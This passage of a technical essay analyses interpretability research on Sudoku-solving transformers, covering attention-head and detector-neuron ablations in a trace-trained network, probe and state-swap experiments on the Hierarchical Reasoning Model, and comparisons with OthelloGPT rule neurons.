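Suppose, with made-up numbers, that each of the three heads adds 0.5 to a digit that its unit lacks and subtracts 1.5 from a digit that its unit contains. A digit's total is then 1.5 − 2(R + C + B), which ranks the digits in the same order as the candidate score from the unit code. The heads can therefore rank the digits in a cell by adding their outputs to the stream.

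The recurrent network in *Learning to Solve Constraint Satisfaction Problems with Recurrent Transformer* divides the rules among its heads differently. When it had three or four heads, separate heads attended to rows, columns and boxes, but these patterns merged when it had fewer. One head could handle all nine rows because the network keeps a vector for each cell, and every cell computes its own attention weights. Kniazev and Fijalkow's network chooses its first placement at a single position, where each head has only one set of weights, so a head can't attend to row 1 for one cell and row 5 for another.

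It could still attend to all the clues at once, since each clue token identifies its cell and digit. Head size may explain why the network splits the board instead. In the standard design, eight heads share the 576 dimensions, so each can write to at most 72. That is enough for the entries for three columns and nine digits, which need 27 dimensions, but not for all nine columns, which need 81.

### Removing a head

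Kniazev and Fijalkow replaced each head's output at the marker with its average over 1,280 puzzles. They then measured the logits of illegal placements, those that would repeat a digit already in the head's region. For comparison, they did the same for a region of the same type that the head doesn't cover.

| Head removed | Change in illegal logits, own region | Change in illegal logits, control region |
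|---|---|---|
| Columns 4 to 6 (layer 4) | +1.43 | −0.17 |
| Rows 7 to 9 (layer 5) | +1.69 | −0.22 |
| Central box (layer 6) | +0.94 | −0.11 |

A logit rise of 1.43 makes an illegal placement about four times as likely relative to a placement whose logit is unchanged. The control regions make general damage an unlikely explanation, because such damage should also affect illegal moves outside the rows, columns or box that the head attends to.

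The figures probably understate what the heads do. The average output still includes the head's response on boards where the digit is present. Suppose a head raises a digit's logit by a when its unit lacks the digit and lowers it by b when its unit contains the digit, and let p be the share of cases where the digit is present. Replacing the output with its average then raises an illegal logit by

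[(1 − p)a − pb] − (−b) = (1 − p)(a + b)

With about 27 clues, p is about a third. If we ignore how later layers react, the full difference between a present and an absent digit would then be about 1.5 times the measured change, or 1.4 to 2.5.

Even the larger figure is far below the drop of almost 25 that Kniazev and Fijalkow caused by transplanting a placement into the record. Other heads may cover the same region, so removing one would leave part of the suppression in place. But most of the difference probably comes from the last MLP, whose output can change sharply when its input changes slightly.

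These heads read from the positions of the clues, but the record that the probes recover is at the marker. The ablation is therefore good evidence about how the network gathers the contents of each region and how those contents affect the scores. It is weaker evidence that the network uses the finished record, which the transplant tests more directly.

### How the output vectors are arranged

A head can lower a digit throughout its region with a single vector because the output vectors of related placements overlap. Kniazev's cosine similarities let us estimate how much of an output vector each group of placements shares. If each vector has length 1 and is a sum of orthogonal parts, the similarity between two vectors is the total squared length of the parts they share. Two 4s that share only a row have a similarity of 0.20, so the part for "4 in this row" accounts for 0.20. Two 4s that share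 only a box have a similarity of 0.07. For two 4s that share both, the measured similarity is 0.36, which leaves about 0.09 for a part shared only by the three cells where that row crosses that box.

| Part of the output vector for "4 at r5c6" | Placements that share it | Share of squared length |
|---|---|---|
| Cell | All nine digits at r5c6 | 0.22 |
| Row and digit | 4 anywhere in row 5 | 0.20 |
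| Column and digit | 4 anywhere in column 6 | 0.20 |
| Box and digit | 4 anywhere in the central box | 0.07 |
| Row, box and digit | 4 in the three cells of row 5 in the central box | 0.09 |
| Column, box and digit | 4 in the three cells of column 6 in the central box | 0.11 |
| Remainder | Only 4 at r5c6 | 0.11 |

On this estimate, almost 90% of a typical output vector consists of parts it shares with other placements. The estimate is rough, because unrelated output vectors aren't perfectly orthogonal and some pairs have similarities as low as −0.035.

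The shared parts of the output vectors don't prove that the network lowers whole rows or raises whole cells in one step. All the 4s in row 5 become illegal at the same moment, so training would tend to give their vectors something in common however the network computes this.

The same geometry suggests that recording a digit in a row and suppressing its repeats might partly be the same operation. If the direction for "row 5 contains a 4" points against the row part of the output vectors, writing that entry would lower the nine logits without any further step. Comparing the unit probes with the output vectors would test this.

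### From the right digit to the right cell

Kniazev and Fijalkow traced the next stage for naked singles, the most common type of placement. They applied the logit lens to 1,073,757 naked singles from 487,725 board states, just before the last MLP. In 98.77% of cases, the correct digit already had the highest logit of the nine digits in its cell, usually by a wide margin.

The network still had to choose which cell to fill. On a starting board with more than a hundred legal placements, many cells have a highest-scoring digit, but most of those digits aren't yet certain. Kniazev and Fijalkow followed the logits through the layers and saw the last MLP raise the logits for all nine digits of a naked-single cell together.

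To find the cause, they compared every neuron in that MLP with every cell, a total of 279,936 pairs. For each pair, they grouped the board states by the number of candidates in the cell and averaged the neuron's activation in each group. They then took the average for exactly one candidate and subtracted the highest average among the other groups. Most differences were close to zero, but 91 neurons had a difference above 3 for some cell. Of the 81 cells on the board, 71 have one such neuron and the other ten have two.

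Each neuron's output vector raises the nine placements in its cell by an average of 3.00, varying by only about 0.10 between digits. Its effect on the other cells averages about −0.02.

Boosting the logits of all nine digits in a cell equally can lead the model to fill that cell without changing which digit is most likely there, because softmax depends only on differences between logits. Adding b to all nine logits leaves the differences between them unchanged, but multiplies the odds of each digit in that cell relative to any placement in another cell by eᵇ.

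Norvig's board starts with three naked singles and 156 other legal placements. Suppose the naked singles have logits of 6 before the last MLP, the other legal placements have 5, and the wrong digits in the three naked-single cells have −2. Then add 11.4, the size of the effect measured below, to all nine digits in each of the three cells. If we ignore illegal placements elsewhere, the probabilities change as follows:

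| Placement | Logit before | Probability before | Logit after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 at r5c6 (naked single) | 6 | 1.7% | 17.4 | 33.2% |
| 1 at r5c6 (wrong digit, same cell) | −2 | 0.0006% | 9.4 | 0.01% |
| 7 at r1c6 (legal, but not forced) | 5 | 0.6% | 5 | 0.0001% |

The 4 at r5c6 is about 3,000 times as likely as the 1 both before and after the boost. The boost raises the 4 from less than 3 times as likely as the 7 at r1c6 to about 240,000 times as likely. The three naked singles end up sharing almost all of the probability equally, which matches a training solver that writes them in random order.

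The detectors also fit the split between where to play and what to play that Kniazev's edits suggested.

The detectors may exist because of the order in which the solver fills cells. It writes every naked single before it looks for a hidden single, so the network has to rank a cell with one candidate above other placements that are just as certain. A network trained on traces without that priority might not need such a strong signal. Kniazev and Fijalkow studied only one network and one kind of trace, and they acknowledge that the circuit might not appear in others.

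In the remaining 1.23% of cases, the wrong digit ranks first, and an equal boost would leave it there. If a puzzle needed 30 naked singles and each independently had a 1.23% chance of failing, the network would complete only about 69% of such puzzles without an error, but it actually solves 97.5%. Either other neurons in the last MLP correct the digit, or the network fills in other cells first and the ranking improves as it does.

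### Removing a detector

For their ablation, Kniazev and Fijalkow chose 1,000 states with two naked singles. In each state, they took the cell that the network was about to fill and replaced the activation of that cell's neuron with the neuron's average. If the cell had two neurons, they did this to both. The other naked single served as a control on the same board.

The correct digit's logit fell by 11.4 and its probability by 0.59, while the logit of the other naked single rose by 0.66. A fall of 11.4 divides the correct digit's odds by about 89,000 relative to an unchanged placement, leaving it almost no probability. Most of the probability it lost went to the other naked single. The standard error of 0.084 implies that the drops had a standard deviation of about 2.7 across states. A drop of zero would be more than four standard deviations below the average, so the neuron evidently matters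 on nearly all the boards.

A boost of 3.00 and a drop of 11.4 look inconsistent at first. Later layers can't have amplified the boost, because none follow the last MLP. The likely answer is that the two figures measure different things. Kniazev and Fijalkow describe 3.00 as the boost from a firing neuron, but they calculated it from the neuron's output weights, which give the effect of an activation of 1. The neuron's actual contribution is

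activation × 3.00

Neurons were selected if their average activation for a naked single was more than 3 above their average for any other number of candidates, so the contribution should be about 9 or more. An activation 3.8 above the neuron's average would give 11.4. The ten cells with two neurons would also raise the figure slightly.

The final normalisation could account for the small rise in the control. If removing the neuron's vector makes the stream shorter, the normalisation divides by a smaller number and the other logits grow. A divisor 4% smaller would be enough to produce the rise for a logit of about 17, which is close to the average Kniazev and Fijalkow measured for the next placement in their transplant experiment.

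The experiment shows that a detector is necessary for choosing its cell when another naked single is available. A useful next experiment would remove the detector for the only naked single on a board, or all 91 detectors at once. The network might then use hidden singles instead, or it might still find the naked singles through a weaker mechanism.

### One rule or 81

The network appears to implement the naked-single rule separately for each of the 81 cells, even though the same rule applies to every cell. This could be interpreted as learning 81 individual cases rather than the general rule.

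Each detector also applies to all nine digits. The network has 91 detectors, but it would need 729 if it had a separate one for each placement of a digit in a cell. The digits around a single cell can leave it with one candidate in up to 52 million ways, and one or two neurons cover them all.

The architecture also largely forces the network to use a separate detector for each cell. At the position where the network selects a placement, one vector holds information about all 81 cells, and each neuron processes that vector once, so no neuron can check r1c1 and then r1c2. Hand-written weights would probably also have a separate detector for each cell, just as a loop over the cells becomes 81 separate checks when a machine runs them all at the same time.

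The number of detectors therefore matters less than how regular they are. If they are copies of one design, a short description can specify all of them, and it is reasonable to say that the network has the general rule in parallel form. The nearly complete coverage by single neurons and the equal treatment of digits support this. The boosts are less uniform in size. They fall between 2.5 and 3.5 per unit of activation for the middle half of the neurons, but the full range is 0.87 to 4.48. Nothing in the architecture ties the detector for r5c6 to the one for r5c7, so training presumably shaped each from its own examples.

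An experiment could test whether a network transfers the naked-single rule between cells. The training traces would fill r5c6 only as a hidden single or a guess, never as a naked single, while filling every other cell in all three ways. If the network still gave priority to a naked single at r5c6, it would have transferred the rule from other cells. If it learns the rule separately for each cell, it should have no naked-single detector for r5c6.

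### The Othello network's local rules

Othello researchers have examined this question in more detail, with more mixed results. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, extended earlier work by Lin and colleagues, who had found neurons that follow explicit local rules. One neuron in an early layer marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's if B4 and C4 are occupied and a player has just moved to A4. The neuron covers only that part of the board, and its rule is approximate because it doesn't check who owns the discs on B4 and C4. Later layers have to correct its mistakes.

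Singh and colleagues automated the search for such rules. For each neuron, they trained a decision tree, a sequence of up to four yes-or-no questions about the board, to predict the neuron's activation. In one later layer, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation for 913 of 2,048 neurons. When the researchers replaced these neurons' activations with the trees' predictions, the network still chose legal moves almost as well as before, whereas removing the neurons sharply reduced its performance.

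To test whether the rules were specific, they then picked two patterns of three squares for each square, either of which makes a move there legal. They removed the neurons assigned to the first pattern and compared boards where only that pattern applied with boards where only the second did. For squares away from the centre, the move's logit fell by 1.85 on the first kind of board and 0.68 on the second. Its probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 34% of cases on the first kind and 8% on the second.

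The difference was in the expected direction, but most of the moves kept much of their probability, and Singh and colleagues conclude that other mechanisms also predict these moves. Removing one or two neurons from the Sudoku network had a far larger and more selective effect. The measures aren't equivalent, though, because an Othello move can become legal through several patterns at once, while a naked single has only one or two detectors.

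A stronger version of the local-rules account failed when tested on the Othello network. *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* describes an attempt to explain how the network computes which discs to flip. Each proposed rule specified a disc, a direction and the number of discs to flip. For every move, the experiment kept the neurons that matched the applicable rules and replaced all the others in the layer with their averages. In most layers, this reproduced the network's flips no better than averaging every neuron. A single neuron had explained the flip in each of two earlier examples, but those examples did not represent the network as a whole. The write-up treats the result as mild evidence against rule-following neurons and notes that the code may contain an error.

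Whether a component looks like a rule also depends on the concepts researchers use to describe it. Zhang (2026), in *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, trained a network on 6×6 Othello and split the computation of each MLP into thousands of rarely active features. Decision trees built from a hand-made list of facts about the game matched 58.1% of the features in the first layer almost perfectly, but only 1.8% in the last. Adding capacity by using many trees per feature helped less than a better list of facts would have. Zhang estimates that 13% to 20% of the features involve concepts missing from the list.

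The Sudoku network doesn't follow this trend, since its clearest neurons are in the last layer. That may be because Kniazev and Fijalkow searched for one concept they already knew how to define. They don't report how many of the layer's other 3,365 neurons have an equally simple description.

The Othello network may still have a board record. Singh and colleagues also trained their trees on linear probe readings, and these trees did about as well as those trained on the true board. The local rules could therefore take their inputs from a shared record and, in the earlier layers, help build it. A similar arrangement would fit the Sudoku results, where heads gather the contents of each unit and detectors respond to individual cells.

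### Local rules and stored answers

Even a rule that covers only one cell or one line of squares differs from memorisation in how many inputs a component handles and whether several components can combine to produce an answer that none of them stores.

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch et al., 2024) identified neurons that language models such as Llama3-8B use for arithmetic with two numbers. About 200 neurons (1.5%) in each middle and later layer were enough to reproduce most of the correct answers. One neuron becomes active for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of all the numbers in that range. For 226 − 68, this only narrows the answer, but other neurons respond to other patterns, and together they give 158 the highest total score.

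Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than memorised answers or a general algorithm. In their account, no neuron stores "226 − 68 = 158", and no group of neurons subtracts digit by digit.

The Sudoku detectors are further from memorisation than these. A range neuron is useful only together with others that narrow the answer in different ways, whereas having exactly one candidate (a naked single) is always enough to justify filling a cell. The attention heads are similarly tied to the rules, since a digit present in a unit is illegal everywhere else in that unit.

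Ablation can also distinguish stored solutions from local rules. Removing a stored solution should harm performance on one puzzle and its close relatives, while removing a local rule should harm performance on every board where the rule applies, including unfamiliar ones, and on no others. Kniazev and Fijalkow tested 1,000 states from puzzles outside the training set. The effect was large and fairly consistent across them, so the detectors aren't stored solutions.

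### Steps without a known circuit

The intermediate steps that lead to the naked-single neurons are still unexplained. A weighted sum of unit entries can't count a cell's blocked digits, because a digit that appears in two of the cell's units is counted twice. An earlier step has to produce a single yes-or-no value for each digit, indicating whether at least one unit contains it. The MLPs in layers 4 to 7 could do this, but Kniazev and Fijalkow describe only the naked-single neurons' outputs and when they activate, and don't trace their inputs.

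Those inputs might also explain why the network kept choosing the cell that Kniazev's edit had left without candidates.

Hidden singles need a different mechanism. At r1c6 on Norvig's board, the 1 is a hidden single, but 4 and 7 are also candidates. Raising all nine digits there would not separate the 1 from the other two, so the network has to raise the 1 specifically, which requires a comparison across the row. If it used a detector for every combination of unit, digit and cell, it would need 27 × 9 × 9 = 2,187 neurons. The last MLP is large enough to hold them, but nobody has shown that they exist.

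It is also unclear how the heads select their regions. Kniazev and Fijalkow analysed what a head writes once it attends to certain clues, but say their work doesn't explain how the head selects those clues. The selection could be fairly simple at the marker, which is the same token in every puzzle. A head could therefore always match the clue tokens against the same property, such as "columns 4 to 6". In the Othello network, according to *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, attention weights hardly change from one game to the next, and most heads attend mainly to one player's moves.

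Such a fixed search is harder to maintain after the first move. The latest token is then usually a placement, which differs from step to step, and the relevant digits include the network's own placements as well as the clues. The network also has to assemble the record again at each new position, which starts from its own token. It can't copy the previous position's finished layer-4 record into layer 4 of the current one, because a head reads only what earlier positions held before its own layer. Kniazev and Fijalkow removed the heads only at the marker, so it remains to be tested whether the same heads do this work throughout the solution.

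Guessing and retracting are the least understood steps. Before a guess, the network has to detect that no singles are left on the board and find a cell with few candidates. To retract a guess, it must detect a contradiction. Afterwards, the heads must ignore the abandoned placements, or another component must cancel what the heads add. The network handles these steps well enough to solve most puzzles that require them, but researchers haven't traced any of them to particular heads or neurons.

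## Probes and ablations in models that revise the whole grid

The unit directions, heads and neurons described so far all come from one trace-trained network. Rodrigues and Kang studied the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), a recurrent model that works on the whole grid, and found that deleting readable information about broken rules barely changed its answers. Whether this contradicts Kniazev and Fijalkow depends on how HRM computes its answers and on what Rodrigues and Kang deleted.

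### Two states for every cell

HRM keeps two states, as Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) explain in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*. Each state has 81 vectors, one for every cell, and each vector has 512 numbers. Two separate four-layer transformers, f_L and f_H, update them:

z_L ← f_L(z_L, z_H + x)

z_H ← f_H(z_H, z_L)

Here x contains a vector for each cell's input, which is either a clue or a blank. The network updates the low-level state z_L twice, then the high-level state z_H once, and repeats this to complete a round. An output layer then converts each cell's vector in z_H into scores for the digits. The network can stop there or carry both states into another round.

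Training compares the model's answer with the solution after every round. It never adjusts one round to help a later one, so each round learns to improve whatever state it receives.

Kniazev and Fijalkow's network has to choose its next placement from a single vector, so that vector has to contain information about the whole board. HRM has no such bottleneck because each of its states has a 512-number vector for each of the 81 cells, or 41,472 numbers in total, and each vector needs only the information relevant to its cell.

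A unit code would therefore look different in HRM. The same weights process every cell, so one direction could mean "this cell's row contains a 4" in all 81 vectors. Three kinds of unit and nine digits would need 27 directions instead of 243. Alternatively, the network might store only each cell's digit and use attention to look up the neighbours' digits when needed. It doesn't have to store the clues, because every low-level update adds them again.

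### Many rounds or one pass

Rodrigues and Kang compared HRM with four other networks of similar size, trained on the same very hard puzzles. A recurrent transformer with only one state solved 51.4% of 500 test puzzles, slightly more than HRM, and a version that shares weights between layers solved 48.4%. A plain transformer, which makes a single pass, never solved more than 0.4%, although it got about 61% of the cells right, counting the clues. A GRU, an older network that processes the cells one after another, solved none.

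The recurrent transformer's score fell from 51.4% to 32.6% after one more epoch of training, so its small lead over HRM means little. The gap between one pass and many rounds is far too large to dismiss for the same reason. Trace-trained models also make many passes, because they run again for every step they write.

A second state can still help. Shen, Su and Kyrillidis (2026), in *One Model, Two Roles*, trained a close relative of HRM that uses the same transformer for both kinds of update and adds the clues only in low-level updates. It solved 60.0% of puzzles, compared with 51.1% for a version with one state and 52.1% for a version that added the clues in both kinds of update. Marking each update with a special token raised that last version's score to 58.2%, so the network seems to benefit from a signal that shows which state is being updated.

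HRM is no longer the most accurate model of its kind. Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, replaced HRM's two transformers with one two-layer network, the Tiny Recursive Model. *Random Recursive Models* (2026) reports that this model's accuracy on the same collection of puzzles is 87.63%, against 55.00% for HRM. The paper also describes a network that applies its layers in random order and solves 87.22%. Without training on the answers from intermediate rounds, that network memorised the training puzzles and did poorly on new ones, so a recurrent design doesn't guarantee that a network learns general rules.

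### Replacing a whole state

Rodrigues and Kang first tested where HRM stores its developing solution by setting either its high-level or its low-level state to zero during one of its 16 rounds, numbered 0 to 15. Without intervention, HRM filled 81.8% of cells correctly on 1,000 puzzles. Zeroing the high-level state lowered accuracy by 6.8 percentage points in round 0 and 26.0 in round 15, when the network has little time left to recover. Zeroing the low-level state lowered it by at most 1 point in each round tested.

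The low-level state still matters, because zeroing it in every round lowered performance by 19.3 points, the same as for the high-level state. Zeroing it once probably does little because the next update can rebuild it from the high-level state and the clues.

After the deletion in round 15, HRM still got about 56% of cells right. The output layer would give every cell the same digit if it read a state of zeros, so the network must have rebuilt part of its answer before the output layer read it. This is close to the plain transformer's 61%, which suggests that the network had roughly one pass to start again.

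Freezing the states gave similar results. Freezing the high-level state near the start lowered accuracy by 9.1 points, but freezing it from round 4 lowered accuracy by only 2.0. Freezing the low-level state had almost no effect. Moving a high-level state from a later round into round 2 improved accuracy by 0.6 to 0.8 points, while moving the round 10 state into rounds 13 to 15 reduced it by 0.2 to 0.6. These differences are small, but they are consistent with a solution that improves from round to round.

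The most informative intervention replaced one of the model's states with the corresponding state from another puzzle. Accuracy was 78.3% without the intervention. Replacing the high-level state lowered it by 60.6 points in round 4 and 66.7 points in round 15, while replacing the low-level state lowered it by only 2.3 points in round 4 and 0.1 points in round 15.

Accuracy fell by 66.7 points, to 11.6% of cells correct. This is about what we would expect if the network gave the donor's solution, because two unrelated solutions agree in about one cell in nine (11.1%). Random digits would score the same, but Rodrigues and Kang also saw the output move towards the donor's constraints and overwrite some of the original clues. The high-level state therefore contains information about a particular puzzle, and the answer depends on that information.

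These experiments don't show how the state encodes that information, because copying a state transfers everything in it, whether the network stores digits, candidates or the contents of units. The role of each state also depends on the task. In the maze version of HRM, copying in the donor's low-level state destroyed most of the correct paths.

On 93 solved puzzles, the average size of the high-level state's change per round fell from about 3.0 to 0.09, but on 107 failed puzzles the state kept changing. Ren and Liu had found failures in which the state settled on a wrong answer, so an average over all failures may combine more than one kind.

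### What the probes read

Rodrigues and Kang trained linear probes on 32,400 individual cells and tested them on 8,100, the equivalent of 400 and 100 complete boards. They probed for each cell's input and for properties of the network's current answer. A cell breaks a rule if its digit appears more than once in its row, column or box.

| Question about a cell | High-level state, round 0 | High-level state, round 15 |
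|---|---|---|
| Which clue does it hold, if any? | 98.5% | 98.9% |
| Is it a clue? | 99.6% | 97.2% |
| Is its current digit correct? | 71.3% | 82.5% |
| Does its digit repeat in the row? | 74.1% | 88.3% |
| Does its digit repeat in the column? | 74.1% | 87.8% |
| Does its digit repeat in the box? | 74.0% | 87.5% |

In the last round, small nonlinear probes scored less than one point higher on average than linear probes, so linear probes could decode almost all of the same information.

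The clues are much easier to read in HRM than in Kniazev and Fijalkow's network, where probes identified only about 80% of the digits in filled cells. The HRM probe's total error rate of 1.1% includes blanks, which make up most of the cells and could hide errors on the clues. Even if every error were on a clue, though, the probe would get at least 96% of the clues right in a puzzle with 23 clues, like Rodrigues and Kang's example. HRM starts with a separate vector for each clue, so it is unlikely to lose this information.

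The scores for correctness and broken rules, which the researchers round to about 90%, are less impressive. The correctness probe scored 82.5%, but HRM gets 81.8% of cells right, so a probe that called every cell correct would score almost as well without using the activations.

The same problem may affect the probes for broken rules. Shen and colleagues' network had 0.84 rule-breaking cells for every wrong cell. If HRM has a similar ratio, about 15% of its cells break a rule, and a probe that always answered "no" would be right at least 85% of the time. For rows alone, it would probably be right more often, since some of those cells conflict only in a column or box. The reported 88% could then be little better than always answering "no", or even worse. Rodrigues and Kang don't give the share of rule-breaking cells, so the probes' advantage over that baseline is unknown.

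The probes did find some consistent signal, because their directions for repeats in the row, column and box are nearly parallel. These directions have a cosine of about 0.95 with each other, compared with a typical size of 0.035 for random directions. They point partly away from the direction for correctness, with a cosine of about −0.33 in the last round.

This near-identity means the three probes mostly detect one fact, something like "this cell is in conflict", rather than separate information about rows, columns and boxes. The labels could cause some of the overlap, since a wrong digit often conflicts in more than one unit.

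### Deleting what the probes read

To test whether HRM uses these directions, Rodrigues and Kang removed them from the activations:

z ← z − (z · ŵ)ŵ

Here ŵ is a probe direction of length 1. The formula removes the part of z along ŵ and leaves the rest unchanged. As a control, the researchers removed the same number of random directions. Accuracy changed very little in either case, and removing the probe directions lowered it no more than removing the random ones.

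This is good evidence that HRM doesn't depend heavily on the particular directions the probes found. It is weaker evidence that HRM doesn't depend on the information itself, partly because the probes may have found the directions imprecisely. Probes trained for the same question with different random seeds had an average cosine similarity of only 0.71. If we treat them as noisy estimates of one true direction, each has a squared cosine similarity of 0.71 with it, so deleting one estimate would leave 1 − 0.71, or 29%, of a signal along the true direction.

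HRM can also work out the conflicts again after the deletion. A cell is in conflict if a neighbour holds the same digit, and the neighbours' vectors still contain their digits. The next attention layer could compare the digits and restore the conflict information the researchers removed.

Most cells aren't in conflict, so deleting a conflict signal may barely change their vectors. The test might be more sensitive if it included only cells where the network later corrects a mistake.

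### Sparse autoencoders

A linear probe finds a direction for a fact that the researcher has chosen. A sparse autoencoder instead learns a large set of directions, usually called features, without being told what they should mean. For an activation vector h, a typical version computes

f = ReLU(Wh + b)

ĥ = Df + c

ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. The list f gives the strength of each feature, and ĥ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of h. Training reduces the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the sum of the strengths in f, so that only a few features are active at a time. Rodrigues and Kang used 2,048 features for HRM's 512 dimensions.

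They encoded the activations, set some features to 0, decoded the result and let HRM continue. They compared the effect of removing the most active features with that of removing the same number of random ones. The table shows the change in Sudoku cell accuracy, in percentage points.

| Features removed | Most active | Random |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | −3.08 | −2.13 |
| 32 | −12.12 | −12.37 |
| 50 | −3.63 | −3.42 |
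| 64 | −3.92 | −4.44 |

The 16 most active features mattered more than 16 random ones, but the difference disappeared for larger sets. Rodrigues and Kang conclude that HRM spreads its computation over many features instead of relying on a few important ones.

A simpler possible explanation is that the autoencoder's reconstruction error caused much of the damage in both columns, whichever features the researchers removed. An autoencoder never reconstructs its input perfectly, and the researchers measured the losses against the untouched network.

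Of the autoencoder's 2,048 features, 704 were never active and another 1,095 were active less than 0.1% of the time, so a random set of 50 would contain only about six of the more active features. It is hard to explain why removing those six would do as much damage as removing the 50 most active features, unless most of the damage has another cause, such as reconstruction error. Passing the activations through the autoencoder without removing any features would measure that error directly.

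Reconstruction error can't explain all the results in the table, though, because it should be the same in every row if every row uses the same autoencoder. Removing 32 features did about three times as much damage as removing 50, which is odd whatever the explanation.

Rodrigues and Kang also tested whether HRM's training method was responsible. They trained one new HRM with gradients through all the updates in a round, and another with the usual shortcut, which passes gradients through only the last update of each state. In the network with full gradients, removing the 50 most active features caused a loss of 29.64 points, and removing 50 random ones caused a loss of 29.63. In the other network, the losses were 1.59 and 1.37. The training method clearly affects how much damage the intervention does, but reconstruction error would also produce such similar losses for the active and random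 features.

None of the features corresponded clearly to a single rule. The strongest correlation with any target was 0.41, for a feature related to conflicts in the box, and that feature was almost as strongly correlated with another target. The researchers also looked for features that indicate naked or hidden singles, but neither was the best match for any of the 14 features they list as most specialised.

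### Which cells attend to each other

A network can apply the rules through attention even without a clear direction for each rule. For each empty cell in their network, Shen and colleagues measured the percentage of its attention that went to the 20 other cells in its row, column or box. The table shows this percentage in low-level updates minus the percentage in high-level updates, in percentage points. The table's last column counts only those of the 20 cells that currently break a rule.

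| Layer | All neighbours, none breaking a rule | All neighbours, at least one breaking a rule | Rule-breaking neighbours only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +5.0 | +1.7 | −1.8 |
| 2 | +1.5 | +0.2 | +0.6 |
| 3 | +13.8 | +4.0 | +2.8 |
| 4 | +24.4 | +3.7 | +3.7 |

In every layer, cells attend more to their neighbours in low-level updates than in high-level ones. The largest difference is 24.4 percentage points, about 47% of the high-level figure, which implies that a cell in that layer gives its neighbours roughly 52% of its attention in high-level updates and 76% in low-level ones. Uniform attention over the 81 cells would give them 25%.

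When some neighbours broke a rule, the low-level updates in the last layer directed all of their extra attention to those cells. In the last two layers, the difference in attention between the updates was larger per rule-breaking neighbour than per other neighbour, so the effect doesn't only reflect more attention to neighbours in general.

Shen and colleagues then restricted attention while the network solved 1,000 puzzles, either in every low-level update or in every high-level update except the last one in each round.

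| Restriction | Cells correct | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 55.2% |
| Low-level updates can't attend to neighbours | 53.7% | 0.0% |
| Low-level updates attend only to neighbours | 64.2% | 12.8% |
| Low-level updates attend only to 20 random cells | 51.1% | 0.0% |
| High-level updates can't attend to neighbours | 59.8% | 0.8% |
| High-level updates attend only to neighbours | 81.7% | 51.2% |

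The random cells serve as a control because they limit attention to the same number of cells but ignore the rules. Access to the real neighbours preserved 13 points more accuracy than access to random cells, but the results varied a lot between the five trained networks, and the difference just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.053).

High-level updates also depend on the neighbours. Blocking the neighbours left almost no puzzles solved, while blocking everything else lowered the solve rate by only 4 points. This part of the experiment had no random control, but the contrast is hard to explain if the network doesn't use information about which cells share a unit.

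The number of rule-breaking cells per wrong cell connects attention with the rules more directly. It rose from 0.84 to 1.41 when low-level updates had to spread their attention evenly over all cells. The network made more mistakes, and those mistakes were less consistent with the rules.

These results suggest that the network's weights encode which cells constrain one another. They don't show that the network stores facts such as "this row contains a 4", since attention could compare the cells' digits again in each update.

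### How far a local change spreads

If HRM passes information along rows, columns and boxes, a change in one cell might affect the other cells in its units most. Miyanishi and Morimura (2026) tested this in *Interaction Locality in Hierarchical Recursive Reasoning* by adding random noise to one cell's vector and measuring how much every cell's vector changed. They calculated

locality = (total change in the cell's box) / (total change in all 81 cells)

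An even spread would give 9/81, or 0.11. HRM scored about 0.37 for both states, and the Tiny Recursive Model scored 0.19 for the high-level state.

However, the box includes the cell that received the noise. When Miyanishi and Morimura left that cell out, the rest of the change was spread almost evenly and was not clearly concentrated in the same row, column or box. If the spread was exactly even, the 0.37 means that about 30% of the change stayed in the original cell. Apart from that cell, the experiment found little sign that information spreads along rows, columns or boxes.

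This may not contradict the attention results, although it seems to. The two studies used different networks, and changes can spread widely even if every attention head connects only cells in the same row, column or box. Any two cells share at least two neighbours, so a change can reach the whole board in two attention layers, and each of HRM's updates has four.

The size and type of the change also matter. Miyanishi and Morimura also calculated the effects of extremely small changes, and these effects did follow the units to some extent. In HRM's low-level updates, about 25% of the influence between different cells was between those that shared a column but not a box, compared with 7.5% for an even spread. Random noise may also disturb many unrelated features at once. Changing the vector for a 4 into the vector for a 7 would better test how information about digits travels.

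### Why the two results differ

Kniazev and Fijalkow's experiments differ from Rodrigues and Kang's in almost every respect.

| | Kniazev and Fijalkow | Rodrigues and Kang |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | One vector of 576 numbers for the next step | Two states, each with 81 vectors of 512 numbers |
| Training data | 2.7 million puzzles with solving steps | 1,000 very hard puzzles and transformed copies, with solutions only |
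| Facts probed | Contents of units and cells, candidates | Clues, correct digits, broken rules |
| Intervention | Copies values from one move later | Deletes directions |
| Random directions as a control | No | Yes |

The choice of facts may explain much of the disagreement. A solver needs facts like "row 5 contains a 4" to choose a digit, whereas "this cell's digit repeats in its row" describes a mistake in the current answer. HRM could rely on the first kind of fact and ignore the second. Rodrigues and Kang didn't probe for the contents of units or for candidates, so their result doesn't show that HRM lacks a unit code or that it wouldn't use one.

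The type of intervention probably matters too. Kniazev and Fijalkow replaced true information with false information, and the logit of the planned move fell by up to almost 25. Deletion only removes information, which a network may be able to recover. In round 15 of HRM, zeroing the whole high-level state caused a drop of 26.0 points, while replacing it with another puzzle's state caused a drop of 66.7. A test that only deleted the state would have greatly underestimated how strongly the answer can depend on its contents.

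HRM's architecture makes recovery easier because it adds the clues in every low-level update and can compare the cells again in later layers and rounds. Kniazev and Fijalkow edited the vector from which their network was about to choose a placement, so only the remaining layers of one pass could repair it.

The training data could produce real differences between the networks. Kniazev and Fijalkow's network probably has naked-single detectors because its training traces fill those cells first. HRM has to give a digit for every cell after every round, including cells it can't yet determine, and nothing in its training rewards it for finding the easy cells first, so its lack of naked-single features is not surprising. HRM also fails on about half of its test puzzles, so its internal representation of the board may be less reliable.

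Kniazev and Fijalkow's transplant lacked a random control, which is a weakness, but this probably doesn't explain the disagreement by itself. In HRM, the probe directions failed to stand out from random ones because deleting either had almost no effect, not because all interventions were destructive. Kniazev and Fijalkow also had controls when they removed attention heads.

### Swapping the experiments

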